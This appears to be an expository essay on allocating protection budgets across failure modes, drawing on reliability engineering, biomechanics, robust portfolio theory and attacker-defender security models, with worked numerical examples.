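Doyle and Carlson tested their model against the sizes of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land and about 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University. The model fit well with d = 2 for fires and d = 1 for files, which in the mid-1990s were mostly ordinary documents cut into linked pieces. But a good fit doesn't show that anyone divided a budget this way. As Doyle and Carlson acknowledge, neither data set came from a deliberate overall optimization, and recent fires follow much the same pattern as historical fires in forests that nobody managed. *Re-inventing Willis* also objects that the theory derives its power law for failure sizes by assuming other power laws. These problems don't affect the rule itself, which is arithmetic, but a designer still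 has to find out how loss depends on spending in the system at hand.

### Raising the weakest part first

Engineers often start with a reliability target for the whole system instead of a fixed budget, and look for the cheapest way to reach it. In a series system, the chance that the system works is the product of the chances that its parts work. The US Defense Department's reliability handbook, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, describes a minimum-effort method for such systems. The designer improves the least reliable part until it matches the next least reliable, then improves those two together, and continues this way until the system meets the target.

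The handbook's example has three subsystems with reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, which give the system a reliability of 0.61. The target is 0.70. Raising the weakest subsystem to 0.85 brings the system to 0.65, and then raising the two weaker ones together to 0.882 brings it to 0.70, so the designer leaves the third at 0.90. The simplest alternative, which the handbook calls equal apportionment, would set a goal of 0.888 for all three. The best subsystem already exceeds that goal, so the other two would have to improve more than the target requires.

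The weakest subsystem gets funded first for two reasons. An extra percentage point of reliability there adds 0.77 points to the system's reliability, compared with 0.68 for the same improvement in the strongest subsystem. Reliability is also usually cheaper to improve when it is low. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Importance and Optimized Reliability Allocation (Analytical)*, a software manual, notes that going from 90 to 91 percent is considerably easier than going from 99.99 to 99.999 percent.

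Another method in the handbook cuts every subsystem's failure rate by the same proportion. In the handbook's example, three subsystems fail 3, 1 and 4 times per 1,000 hours, and the whole system may fail only 5 times. Equal proportional cuts lower the rates to about 1.9, 0.6 and 2.5, while the minimum-effort method lowers them to 2, 1 and 2. If halving a failure rate takes the same effort in any subsystem, the minimum-effort method takes 22 percent less work to reach the same total.

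The minimum-effort method assumes that the same improvement from the same starting point takes equal effort in every subsystem. The handbook warns that this may not be true. If the weakest part is a custom engine and the next weakest is a cheap valve, the designer may do better to improve the valve first. ReliaSoft accounts for such differences by giving each component a "feasibility" value, but concedes that the choice of value is subjective when there are no cost data. *Extension of Minimum Effort Method for Non‐Series‐Parallel Systems (1989)* points out that the standard method also covers only series systems. Designers therefore cannot use it to decide how much to spend on a backup.

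### Mixed chains

Alexander, who used a model to find the best safety factor for a single bone, also asked how an animal should divide strength among the bones of a limb. If every load and strength were known exactly, all the links of a chain should be equally strong, because the weakest would break first and any extra strength in the others would be wasted. When strength or load is unpredictable, any link may turn out to be the weakest, so extra strength has some value in every link. It makes sense to add more where it takes few resources or where the link's load or strength varies most. Alexander called the result a mixed chain.

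Suppose that the smith makes a chain of three links whose loads and strengths vary independently. The first is an ordinary link with a spread s of 0.3. The second has the same spread, but strength in it costs a quarter as much. The third costs the same as the first but has a spread of 0.6. A break does a hundred times as much harm as the cost of an ordinary link with a factor of one. The same calculation that gave the best factor for a single link now gives three different factors:

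| Link | Best factor | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3 | 1 in 450 |
| Cheap | 2.7 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Variable | 4.1 | 1 in 110 |

This chain breaks about once in 83 cases. If the smith spent the same money giving all three links the same safety factor, that factor would be 3.2, and the chain would break once in 36 cases, nearly always at the variable link. If he gave all three the same chance of failure, the chain would break once in 54. So neither equal factors nor equal chances of failure are best when the links differ in price and variability. In the best chain, the variable link has the highest factor and still breaks most often, because each further reduction in its risk takes so much steel. Strengthening it at the others' expense would make the chain break more often, so its share of the breaks is not evidence that the smith neglected it.

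Biologists have found unequal safety factors in animal limbs. In *Diversity of Limb Bone Safety Factors for Locomotion in Terrestrial Vertebrates*, Blob, Espinoza and colleagues report that an alligator's humerus (upper front leg bone) has a higher safety factor than its femur (upper hind leg bone), possibly because strengthening the humerus takes fewer resources. Sandy Kawano and colleagues compared the same two bones in tiger salamanders walking across a platform and, according to the research institute NIMBioS, found that the front legs could better withstand unusually high loads.

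These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Alexander expected mixed chains where some bones require more resources than others, where some bones meet more variable loads, or where safety factors are generally high. Any of these could explain a difference between two bones, and salamanders have high safety factors in both. The two bones are also similar in size, so a difference in the resources they require is not an obvious explanation. A stronger test would first measure the resources each bone requires and how much its loads vary, then predict which bone should have the higher safety factor.

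### Designs tuned to expected disturbances

Dividing a budget to minimize expected loss leaves rare failures poorly protected. In the four-mode example, the most common failure causes a loss of 1.0 and the rarest a loss of 11.1. Carlson and Doyle used the term "highly optimized tolerance" for the condition of systems tuned this way by design or evolution. Such systems cope very well with the disturbances they were built for but can be extremely sensitive to others.

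Carlson and Doyle demonstrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each site holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, most likely near one corner. Nothing happens if it lands on an empty site, but if it lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterward, averaged over all the places the spark might land.

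Planting more trees adds timber but also connects them. In a large forest planted at random, one connected cluster stretches across the whole forest once trees cover about 59 percent of the sites, and planting more trees after that reduces the yield. A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle tried two methods. In the first, they searched for the best positions for straight firebreaks across the grid. In the second, they started with bare ground and planted one tree at a time, always on the site that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9.

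Both methods put many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires therefore stay small, but a spark in an area with few firebreaks burns a large patch. Fire sizes have a heavy tail, like the power law that required such large safety factors for a hundred parts, even though the sparks follow a bell curve, which has a thin tail. A long record of small fires in such a forest is poor evidence of how large the next one could be.

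The tuned forest is fragile in two ways. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because a large patch is a bigger target. And if a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread through it to the next patch. Neither change makes much difference to a forest planted at random, but that forest has a much lower yield. The first weakness comes from concentrating firebreaks where sparks were expected and leaving large patches where they were not. Evenly spaced firebreaks would avoid that weakness but not the second, since a tree can grow in any firebreak. Moving firebreaks does not reduce the second danger, so the designer has to make them wider or add more.

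Carlson and Doyle say that designers can protect against such surprises by giving up some yield, and that a common way to do this is to operate below the peak. In the forest, this means planting fewer trees and leaving more empty ground between them. The empty ground is an ordinary safety margin, and it reduces the owner's timber yield every year.

The model rests on several strong assumptions. The first three are that the designer knows the pattern of sparks, for instance from past fires, that there is only one spark at a time, and that a complete firebreak always stops a fire. Another is that harm is proportional to the area burned. A designer who considered large fires disproportionately harmful would put more firebreaks in the areas where sparks are rare. The last is that the placement of firebreaks doesn't affect where sparks land, which is reasonable for lightning but not for arson.

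Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of strength and fragility in power grids, computer networks and living cells. A power grid, for example, withstands most disturbances but can suffer a huge blackout from a small initial fault. Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", but its sensitivity to a changed pattern doesn't depend on the details of forests. Whenever a designer moves protection from a rare failure to a common one, a mistake about which failure is rare does more damage. Doyle and Carlson add that the more closely a design fits the estimated chances of failure, the better it performs and the greater its potential risk, with the worst errors likely to involve the failures that seemed least probable.

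## Dividing a budget when the chances of failure are unknown

The targeted plan for the four failure modes has an expected loss of 1.92 only if the owner has the chances right. If the owner has ranked the modes exactly backwards, the mode with the 70 percent chance got only 8 percent of the budget, and the expected loss is 9.0, of which 7.8 comes from that mode.

Equal shares lose 3.0 whatever the chances are. When the estimate is right, that is 1.08 more than the targeted plan loses.

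### How likely the mistake has to be

Let w be the probability that the ranking is backwards. The two plans do equally well when

1.92·(1 − w) + 9.01·w = 3.00

which gives w ≈ 0.15. An owner who sees more than about a 15 percent chance of a full reversal should therefore prefer equal shares to the targeted plan.

A milder mistake than a full reversal would be that the estimate is worthless and all four modes are equally likely. The targeted plan would then lose 5.0, and equal shares would be better only if the chance of this mistake exceeded 35 percent. Ignoring an estimate completely therefore makes sense only when there is considerable doubt about it.

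When the chance of reversal is 15 percent, these two plans tie, and a third plan beats both. To find it, the owner averages the two sets of chances, with a weight of 85 percent on the estimate and 15 percent on its reverse. This gives the modes chances of about 0.60, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.12. The owner then divides the budget in proportion to the square roots of these chances, as before. This hedged allocation still favors the suspected weak point but leaves every mode a fair amount of protection.

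| Plan | Shares of the budget | Loss if the estimate is right | Loss if it is backwards | Average at a 15% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.49, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 | 1.92 | 9.01 | 3.00 |
| Equal | 0.25 each | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Hedged | 0.41, 0.23, 0.17, 0.19 | 2.15 | 4.30 | 2.47 |

The hedge costs 0.23 more than the targeted plan if the estimate is right and saves 4.7 if it is backwards. Most of the difference comes from raising the last mode's share of the budget from 8 to 19 percent, mainly by reducing the first mode's large share.

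The owner needs a value for w to compute the hedge and may have no basis for one, but a rough guess is good enough. The hedge designed for a 15 percent chance of reversal beats both of the other plans whenever the real chance is between about 5 and 40 percent. Averaging the targeted and equal shares is cruder, but its expected loss at a 15 percent chance of reversal is 2.54, almost as low as the hedge's 2.47. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, cites a similar result for investing from Tu and Zhou (2011), that a combination of equal division and a more sophisticated rule can outperform either one alone.

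However, this hedge is designed for one particular mistake. It gives the third mode the smallest share, 17 percent, and if every failure were of that kind, the loss would be 4.9. That is much better than the targeted plan's worst case of 11.1, but worse than the 3.0 that equal shares guarantee.

### The minimax argument and its condition

An owner with no usable estimate of the chances of failure can use minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because it requires no probabilities. With equal shares, the worst outcome is a loss of 3. Any other division gives some failure mode less than a quarter of the budget, and if that mode occurs, the loss is more than 3. Equal shares are therefore the minimax choice.

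The example assumes that the failure modes are alike, in that a given share of the budget reduces the loss equally in each. When parts differ in cost or consequence, "the same protection for every part" can mean three different things, and minimax corresponds to only one of them.

A workshop has three hoists. The second has a chain three times as long as the others, so raising its safety factor by one takes 3 units of steel instead of 1. The third lifts its loads over people, so a break there does eight times as much harm as a break at either of the others. One of the hoists will have to lift an unusual load, and nobody knows which. The chance that this load exceeds n times the expected one is 1/n³, the same heavy-tailed curve that led to such large factors for a hundred parts. The smith has 15 units of steel to divide among the three chains.

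| Meaning of "uniform" | Safety factors | Steel | Expected loss if the unusual load falls on that hoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal factors | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 9, 3 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.30 |
| Equal spending | 5, 1.7, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.01, 0.22, 0.06 |
| Equal remaining loss | 2.5, 2.5, 5 | 2.5, 7.5, 5 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 |

Losses are in multiples of the harm from a break at the first hoist. The last row is the minimax choice because its worst expected loss is 0.06, compared with 0.22 and 0.30 in the other rows. It gives the hoists different safety factors and spends different amounts on them. If the smith moved steel from any hoist to another, the hoist that lost steel would become the worst case.

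If only the lengths of the chains differed, minimax would give all three hoists the same safety factor but not the same amount of steel. If the harm also differed, or if one hoist's loads varied more than another's, the factors would differ too. A rule that requires the same factor everywhere is minimax only among parts whose failures do similar harm and whose loads and strengths vary to a similar degree. A rule that gives every part the same money is minimax only if the parts also have the same price. Someone who inherits a "uniform" standard should check which quantity it holds constant, because the first row of the table looks even but leaves the people under the third hoist with the greatest risk.

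### Does minimax waste evidence?

The minimax rule divides the budget as if an opponent chose which failure mode will occur. That can be realistic when there is an opponent, but corrosion occurs without regard to which part is thinnest. The rule also gives a failure that almost never happens as much weight as one that happens every week.

Minimax gives absurd results when the harms are very unequal. If the fourth mode does 100 times as much harm as each of the others, minimax gives it 84 percent of the budget and the other three about 5 percent each. The loss is then about 18 whichever mode occurs, and the plan is the same even if the fourth mode has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. An owner who trusted that estimate, and thought the other three modes equally likely, would give the fourth mode about 0.6 percent of the budget.

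The review *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi, 2021) traces worst-case optimization to a 1973 method that gave each uncertain quantity a range and assumed that all of them would take their worst values together. That rarely happens, and many practitioners still find the classical approach too pessimistic. One remedy is to consider only the worst cases that the evidence allows. In distributionally robust optimization, for example, planners have partial information about the probabilities and guard against the worst distribution consistent with it.

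Even limited evidence about the chances of failure can help considerably. Suppose the owner distrusts the four estimated chances but is confident that the first mode causes at least half of all failures. Giving that mode 37 percent of the budget and each of the others 21 percent then provides the best guarantee. The expected loss can't exceed 2.73 if the owner's belief is true, and it is 2.33 if the original estimate was right. Equal shares would lose 3.00 in both cases. If the estimated ranking of the modes is backwards, the plan loses 3.7, compared with 9.0 for the targeted plan.

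*Large-Scale Resilience Planning for Wildfire-Prone Electricity-System via Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem for power lines that might start fires. The method uses data to set a range for the number of ignitions on each segment. It then sorts the segments into random groups and limits how far each group as a whole can depart from its forecast, so the planner doesn't have to prepare for every segment having its worst season at once.

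Another remedy is to minimize regret, the difference between a plan's loss and the loss of the best plan for what actually happened. If the estimate must be either right or backwards, the targeted plan has a regret of 0 in the first case and 7.1 in the second. Equal shares have a regret of 1.1 in both. Shares of 0.31, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.31 give the lowest maximum regret, losing 2.80 in either case, for a regret of 0.9. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) uses a relative version of this rule to choose a mixture of ways to manage a forest. In simulations of 30 years under two climate scenarios, with outcomes from no fires to very severe ones, the resulting mixtures performed better under both good and bad conditions. According to Ghahtarani and colleagues, regret-based solutions perform better on average than classical worst-case ones but are much harder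 to compute.

The objection therefore holds against plain minimax, but it doesn't justify returning to the targeted plan. An owner can use a ranking, a lower limit or a range without trusting four exact probabilities. Plain minimax makes sense when the owner can't defend even a rough statement of that kind, or when it sacrifices little.

### Equal division among investments

The best-known theorem in favor of equal division comes from investing. In *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) consider an investor who has to divide a fixed sum among N assets. The investor has a best guess about the probabilities of future losses but doesn't fully trust it. So the investor considers every set of probabilities within a distance κ of the guess and picks the division with the lowest worst-case risk. This distance, called the Kantorovich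 or Wasserstein distance, is roughly the average amount by which one would have to shift the possible losses to turn one set of probabilities into the other.

For several common measures of risk, Pflug and colleagues prove that

worst-case risk = risk under the best guess + C·κ·‖w‖

Here w is the list of shares, C is a constant that depends on the measure of risk, and ‖w‖ measures how concentrated the shares are. If the investor measures risk by the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the loss, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. For four assets, ‖w‖ is 0.50 with equal shares, 0.59 with the targeted plan, and 1 with everything in one asset.

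The first term contains all the investor's evidence. The second depends only on the amount of doubt and how concentrated the holdings are. Concentration matters because a given shift in losses does the most damage when it falls on large holdings. As κ grows, the second term outweighs the first, and the best division approaches equal shares.

Pflug and colleagues also applied the method to 151 weekly returns on seven market indices from 2007 to 2010. When they measured risk by the average loss in the worst cases, the best division became exactly equal at a distance of 0.026, well below the 0.0734 at which the theorem guarantees it. They offer the theorem to explain why such a simple rule does so well when market models are inaccurate, but they don't recommend equal division in general. In a 2009 comparison that Noguer i Alonso cites, none of fourteen optimizing models consistently beat equal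 division on new data. Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, said he split his own retirement contributions evenly between stocks and bonds to minimize future regret.

Experience in finance shows that the errors in an estimate can do more harm than the estimate does good. But expected returns on investments are much harder to learn from data than the failure rate of a common valve, so an engineer with records of thousands of broken links has less reason than an investor to ignore the estimates.

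### From portfolios to parts

Equal shares are also the minimax choice for the four modes. However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to parts, because a share of a portfolio exposes the holder to a hazard, whereas a share of a protection budget defends against one. Both arguments lead to equal shares when the options are alike, but they lead to opposite departures from equal shares when the options differ.

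Noguer i Alonso proves that an investor whose beliefs about the assets are interchangeable should hold equal amounts of each. If the investor knows how much each asset fluctuates and has interchangeable beliefs about everything else, an asset that fluctuates twice as much should get half as much money. But in the smith's three-link chain, the link with twice the spread needed the highest safety factor and the most steel. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, notes that the theorem requires similar uncertainty about every option, and that an investor or donor with one well-understood good option might just choose it. A designer who did the same would reinforce the best-understood part and neglect the others.

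The theorem also depends on the investor having to invest a fixed sum. Carassus and Wiesel (2024), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, extend it to other constraints and find that, as ambiguity grows, the best strategy approaches the allowed holdings w with the smallest norm ‖w‖. The limit is equal division if the investor must keep a fixed total in the market. An investor who may stay out would hold nothing, but for a designer, spending nothing on protection is the most dangerous choice.

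The result also depends on what is unknown. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, consider an investor who knows how each asset behaves on its own but doesn't know whether the assets rise and fall together. In the worst case they all fall at once, and spreading the money doesn't help. Under many measures of risk, the best choice is then to put everything into the best asset instead of dividing the money equally.

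Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, consider a planner with two units of protection for three buildings in an earthquake zone, where a full unit guarantees that a building survives. If the planner fully protects two buildings, exactly one collapses. If each building gets two thirds of a unit, each has a one in three chance of collapse. The expected number of collapses is still one, but nobody knows how the three chances are linked. All three buildings might stand on the same bad ground and fall together. Blanchet and colleagues prove that spreading protection more evenly always increases the uncertainty about the total number of collapses that comes from not knowing how the chances are linked.

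Whether that matters depends on how the buildings work together. If they form a series system, such as three stages of one production line, the concentrated plan is certain to stop production. With equal protection, the probability of a stoppage is between one third and one, so equal protection can't do worse. If the buildings are backups for one another, such as three hospitals of which the town needs only one, the concentrated plan is certain to leave the town with a hospital, while equal protection has up to a one in three chance of losing all three. Unknown links between failures are therefore an argument against equal protection only when the buildings are backups.

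The proof also assumes that each further unit of protection achieves at least as much as the one before. In the four-mode example, however, the first bit achieves the most. Most physical parts are probably closer to that example, since the first centimeter of a beam does more good than the tenth. With such parts, leaving one unprotected to make the total predictable raises the average loss.

### Giving up some average performance

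The hedge protects the owner if the estimated chances of failure are wrong. Even when the estimates are right, the owner may have reason to move away from the targeted plan, because a plan with a low average loss can still lead to a few enormous losses.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, make this case with the forest that Carlson and Doyle used to demonstrate highly optimized tolerance. They compare its planner to a gambler who always maximizes total return and is therefore certain to go broke eventually. Their own planner maximizes the average of

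(1 − s)^α / α

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1 this amounts to maximizing the average yield. Lower values of α count large fires more heavily, and when α is below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

In a forest of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield was 0.904 with α = 1, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Lowering α made large fires much rarer and ruled out a fire that burned everything. Newman and colleagues consider the lost yield small, and it is small relative to the total, because most of the forest survives under any sensible plan. But the share of the forest that yields no timber, because it burned or had to be cleared for firebreaks, grew from 9.6 percent with α = 1 to 11.2 percent with α = −5, an increase of about a sixth.

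They also warn that risk aversion could raise the expected loss more in other models, including the one behind the four-mode example. A risk-averse owner in that example could minimize the average of 1/r² instead of 1/r, which makes each share proportional to the cube root of the mode's chance. The shares become 0.41, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.12. The expected loss rises by about 5 percent, from 1.92 to 2.02, and the largest possible loss falls from 11.1 to 7.0. A more cautious owner could move closer to equal shares, which would raise the expected loss toward 3.00.

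Newman and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that a risk-averse forest would also withstand design errors and changes in the pattern of sparks. Its largest patches are smaller, so if a gap in a firebreak joins two of them, the combined patch is smaller too. In the four-mode example, the conjecture holds for at least one mistake. If the ranking is backwards, the risk-averse shares lose 6.0 instead of 9.0.

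*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) provides indirect evidence from forests of the same size. The grid was divided into square plots, and each plot's owner planted trees to suit that plot alone. Most owners protected their own land, and with as few as 16 owners the firebreaks were spread almost evenly, with little relation to where lightning was likely. The experimenters then moved the center of the lightning to random places. Forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners suffered much less from the change than a forest with a single planner. With fewer than 256 owners, the yield under the original lightning was also close to the best possible in many settings.

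This supports spreading protection, but it supports only part of the conjecture. Large fires became more common as the number of owners grew, so these forests tolerated a change in the lightning without the reduction in the size of large fires that Newman and colleagues relied on. An owner who wants both tolerance to change and protection against very large fires has to spread protection evenly and also limit the largest loss. Evidence that a design does one of these doesn't show that it does the other.

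### Modes missing from the list

Every plan so far divides the budget among a list of failure modes, so a mode missing from the list gets nothing under the targeted plan, equal shares or any hedge between them. Minimax doesn't help, because its worst case is drawn from the same list.

Spare strength covers some unlisted causes, such as an unforeseen jerk on a chain. But it helps only if the part is on the list and extra strength would prevent the failure. Extra strength would not have prevented the failure of the Shuttle's cold O-rings.

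Equal shares also depend on how the owner lists the failure modes. Pflug and colleagues describe an experiment in which Benartzi and Thaler asked people to divide money among the funds in imaginary pension plans. Many split it evenly, so people whose list contained more stock funds put more into stocks. Similarly, if the owner of the four-mode system lists the first mode as two, cracks at the welds and cracks elsewhere, equal division gives cracks 40 percent of the budget instead of 25, and the other three modes 20 percent each. That may be right if the two kinds of crack need separate protection, but if the same measure prevents both, the owner has moved money for no reason. The owner should therefore list modes separately only if they need separate protection.

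The only remedy for a missing mode is to look for it, through tests, inspections or a review by someone new to the system, and that takes money from the same budget. If the owner of the four-mode system spends a tenth of the budget on the search, the expected loss from the known modes rises from 1.92 to 2.24 under the targeted plan and from 3.00 to 3.44 under equal shares. The search is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from unlisted modes by more than that increase, which is 0.32 under the targeted plan and 0.44 under equal shares.

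## When an opponent picks the weak point, or failures can teach

In the four-mode system, the chances of failure stayed the same whatever the owner protected, but a thief or saboteur can choose where to attack. If an opponent can see how the owner has divided the budget and wants to do as much damage as possible, the old frequencies of 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent no longer matter. Under the targeted plan, the opponent always attacks the mode that received 8 percent of the budget and causes a loss of 11.1. Zhuang and Bier (2007) treat attackers' ability to adapt to defenses as the fundamental difference between intentional attacks and natural disasters.

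The minimax rule suits an opponent who wants to cause the owner the greatest possible loss. Most opponents want something else, such as money or publicity, and the owner can only guess how much they value each target.

### Where card fraud went

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for purchases in shops, fraud there fell as expected, but according to Böhme and Moore (2010), they did not foresee how quickly criminals would change tactics. Criminals kept copying British cards but withdrew the money from cash machines abroad, which lacked the new protection. "Card-not-present" fraud, in which a criminal uses the card's details without the card, rose well above the banks' forecasts. Many banks then began issuing readers that check a PIN for online payments too.

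Fraud of this kind still accounted for 71 percent of UK card fraud losses in 2025, or £423.5 million of £594.9 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). More recently, criminals have begun to bypass the banks' defenses by persuading customers to send the money themselves. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from these "authorized" payments rose by 22 percent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, while losses from unauthorized fraud fell by 2 percent, to £343.5 million.

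These figures don't show how much of the new fraud is old fraud that moved. Unauthorized losses fell by about £7 million while authorized losses rose by about £57 million, so displacement probably explains only part of the increase. People also shop online far more than they did when banks introduced PINs. Still, a bank that judged the PIN only by fraud in shops would have overestimated its benefit.

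### Two targets and an attacker with unknown tastes

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) model a defender who has to protect several locations from an attacker who will strike one of them. An attack on a location succeeds with probability p, which falls as the defender spends more there. The first dollar lowers p the most, and no finite sum brings it to zero. A successful attack is worth a to the attacker, and the defender loses d. The attacker sees the defenses and strikes wherever a·p is largest. The defender knows d but has only a rough idea of a. In an earlier report of the same name, Bier (2005) gives the example of Sleeping Beauty Castle at Disneyland, which might attract terrorists out of proportion to the damage an attack there would do.

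Suppose that there are two sites and the defender has no idea which one the attacker prefers. A simple way to express this is to draw the attacker's two values independently from the same exponential distribution. The chance that the attacker strikes site 1 is then p₁/(p₁ + p₂), and

expected loss = (d₁·p₁² + d₂·p₂²) / (p₁ + p₂)

In the table, the chance of a successful attack on site 2 stays at 50 percent, and only the protection of site 1 changes. Losses are in multiples of site 1's value.

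| Chance that an attack on site 1 succeeds | Chance that the attacker chooses site 1 | Expected loss, sites equally valuable | Expected loss, site 2 ten times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 20% | 29% | 0.41 | 3.63 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.46 | 4.55 |

When the sites are equally valuable, protecting site 1 reduces the expected loss until an attack there has about a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Further protection increases the loss, even if it is free, because it sends too many attacks to site 2. Perfect protection of site 1 would bring the expected loss back up to 0.50, the same as when an attack on either site has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. When site 2 is ten times as valuable, the defender should leave site 1 unprotected, so that two thirds of attacks go to the less valuable site.

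A limited budget strengthens the case for leaving some sites undefended, because the money saved can protect the valuable ones. Bier criticizes US antiterrorism grants on these grounds. Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the total, so about 40 percent of the money was split equally among the states regardless of size or risk. This seemed fair to the states but left less for the likelier targets. An official from a rural county in Washington State complained that the county had received equipment it wouldn't use but Seattle could have used.

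The argument gets stronger as the number of sites grows. If N sites look alike to the defender, each has a 1/N chance of attack, but protecting each one still costs the same. Beyond some number, protecting any of them costs more than it saves. Bier concludes that a defender with a great many valuable targets can either concentrate on the few that attackers most want or make attacks less attractive in general, for example through better intelligence or the threat of retaliation.

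These results assume that the attacker always strikes somewhere. Bier also considers an attacker who gives up unless a·p exceeds K, the value of whatever else the attacker could do. Protection can then prevent attacks as well as move them, so hardening site 1 does less harm to site 2. Hausken, in *Choosing what to protect*, points out that the model also leaves out how much effort the attacker puts into each attack. A determined attacker might overcome protection that would have sent a casual one elsewhere.

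### Should the defender publish the plan?

Bier and colleagues find that the defender does better by making the allocation public. If the attacker has already guessed the defender's best secret plan, publishing it changes nothing, so publicity can't leave the defender worse off. The defender may also be able to publish a different plan that steers the attacker toward a less valuable site, as a visible camera may send a burglar elsewhere.

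Bier lists several cases where secrecy is probably better:

- Some defenses can't be spread thinly. An airline can't put a third of an air marshal on every flight, so it helps to hide which flights have one.
- The attacker may not know which targets are valuable. A hacker looking for a company's secrets could learn where they are from the strongest defenses.
- Some attackers take pride in defeating strong defenses, so a visible defense attracts them.

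A defender who has divided the budget badly should also keep the division secret. Publishing a plan helps only if it leads attackers to targets the defender would rather they chose.

### Twenty-five threats

In Bier's model, the defender decides once and the attacker attacks once. Böhme and Moore let the two play repeatedly, so the defender can learn from each attack. Their "iterated weakest link" model is a series system in which one asset worth $1 million faces 25 threats, each with its own defense, and the attacker needs only one threat to succeed.

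In units of $1,000, the defender expects the easiest threat to cost the attacker 15, the next 16, and so on up to 39. The true costs differ from these estimates by random errors that follow a bell curve. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest undefended threat, and attacks only if it is profitable. Each attack costs the defender 25. The returns that Böhme and Moore report are consistent with a first defense that costs 1 a year, with each further defense costing 0.1 more than the one before. Eleven defenses then cost 16.5 a year, and all 25 cost 55.

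The total costs in this table follow from those returns, with each round of the game taken as a year.

| | No uncertainty | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 4 | Standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender chooses once** | | | | |
| Threats protected | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Years with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Defenses plus losses, per year | 16.5 | 19.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
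| **Defender can respond** | | | | |
| Threats protected at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Years with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Defenses plus losses, per year | 16.5 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 22.3 |

If the attacker gains what the defender loses, attacks that cost up to 25 are worth making. With no uncertainty about costs, there are 11 such attacks, and the defender blocks them all. With slight uncertainty, the twelfth threat might cost the attacker less than it appears to. Blocking it costs 2.1 units a year and reduces the expected loss by 3.9, so the defender blocks it too.

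With high uncertainty, a defender who must choose once protects nothing. Covering every threat would cost 55 units a year to prevent a loss of 25. Partial coverage doesn't work either, because the attacker needs only one cheap threat that the defender missed. The defender can buy at most fourteen defenses for less than 25 units. At a standard deviation of 4, those fourteen cost 23.1 units and still leave a 36 percent chance of an attack, so the expected total is 32, compared with 25 for doing nothing.

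A defender who can respond to attacks does better to block the most obvious threats, wait for an attack, block whatever the attacker used, and repeat this until attacks are no longer profitable. Each attack costs 25 units once, but an unnecessary defense costs about 2 units every year. At a standard deviation of 4, this approach reduces the yearly total from 25 to 19.5. Böhme and Moore therefore argue that some security breaches are a by-product of sensible spending, although breached companies have an obvious interest in believing this. They also find that when defenses require a large initial investment, moderately uncertain defenders should protect more from the start.

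### Learning which parts to reinforce

A defender can start without knowing any of the weak points and learn them from attacks. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) analyzes a simple rule for doing this. After each attack, the defender adds a certain percentage to the weight of every part the attacker used, then scales the whole allocation back to the budget. Money gradually moves from parts that nobody attacks to parts that someone does. Because the defender sees which weak points each attack used, this is one way to find failure modes missing from an owner's list.

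Barth and colleagues compare this rule with the best fixed division of the budget, chosen with complete knowledge of the system. They prove that the attacker's average profits under the two approaches converge, even if the attacker sees every allocation before striking. For 25 equally defensible parts, their formula limits the attacker's extra profit per attack to about 17 percent of the defense budget after 100 attacks and about 4 percent after 1,000. The rule can also do better than a fixed plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker, because real attackers overlook some weaknesses and the defender doesn't have to spend money on them.

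The proof assumes the defender can move money freely between parts and can survive many attacks. A builder can't move steel from one column of a finished bridge to another the way a company can reassign programmers in a week. Barth and colleagues also warn against overreacting to the latest attack. They advise counting all past attacks but giving the older ones less weight.

### When the first failure is the last

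Böhme and Moore's defender cares only about average costs, can recover from every loss, and learns from every attack which link was weak. An owner who dislikes risk would still choose zero defenses, because an undefended owner loses 25 units a year for certain, while every partial defense costs more on average and is also riskier. When there is a chance to respond, however, such an owner would start with more than nine or seven defenses, because waiting replaces a steady expense with occasional large losses.

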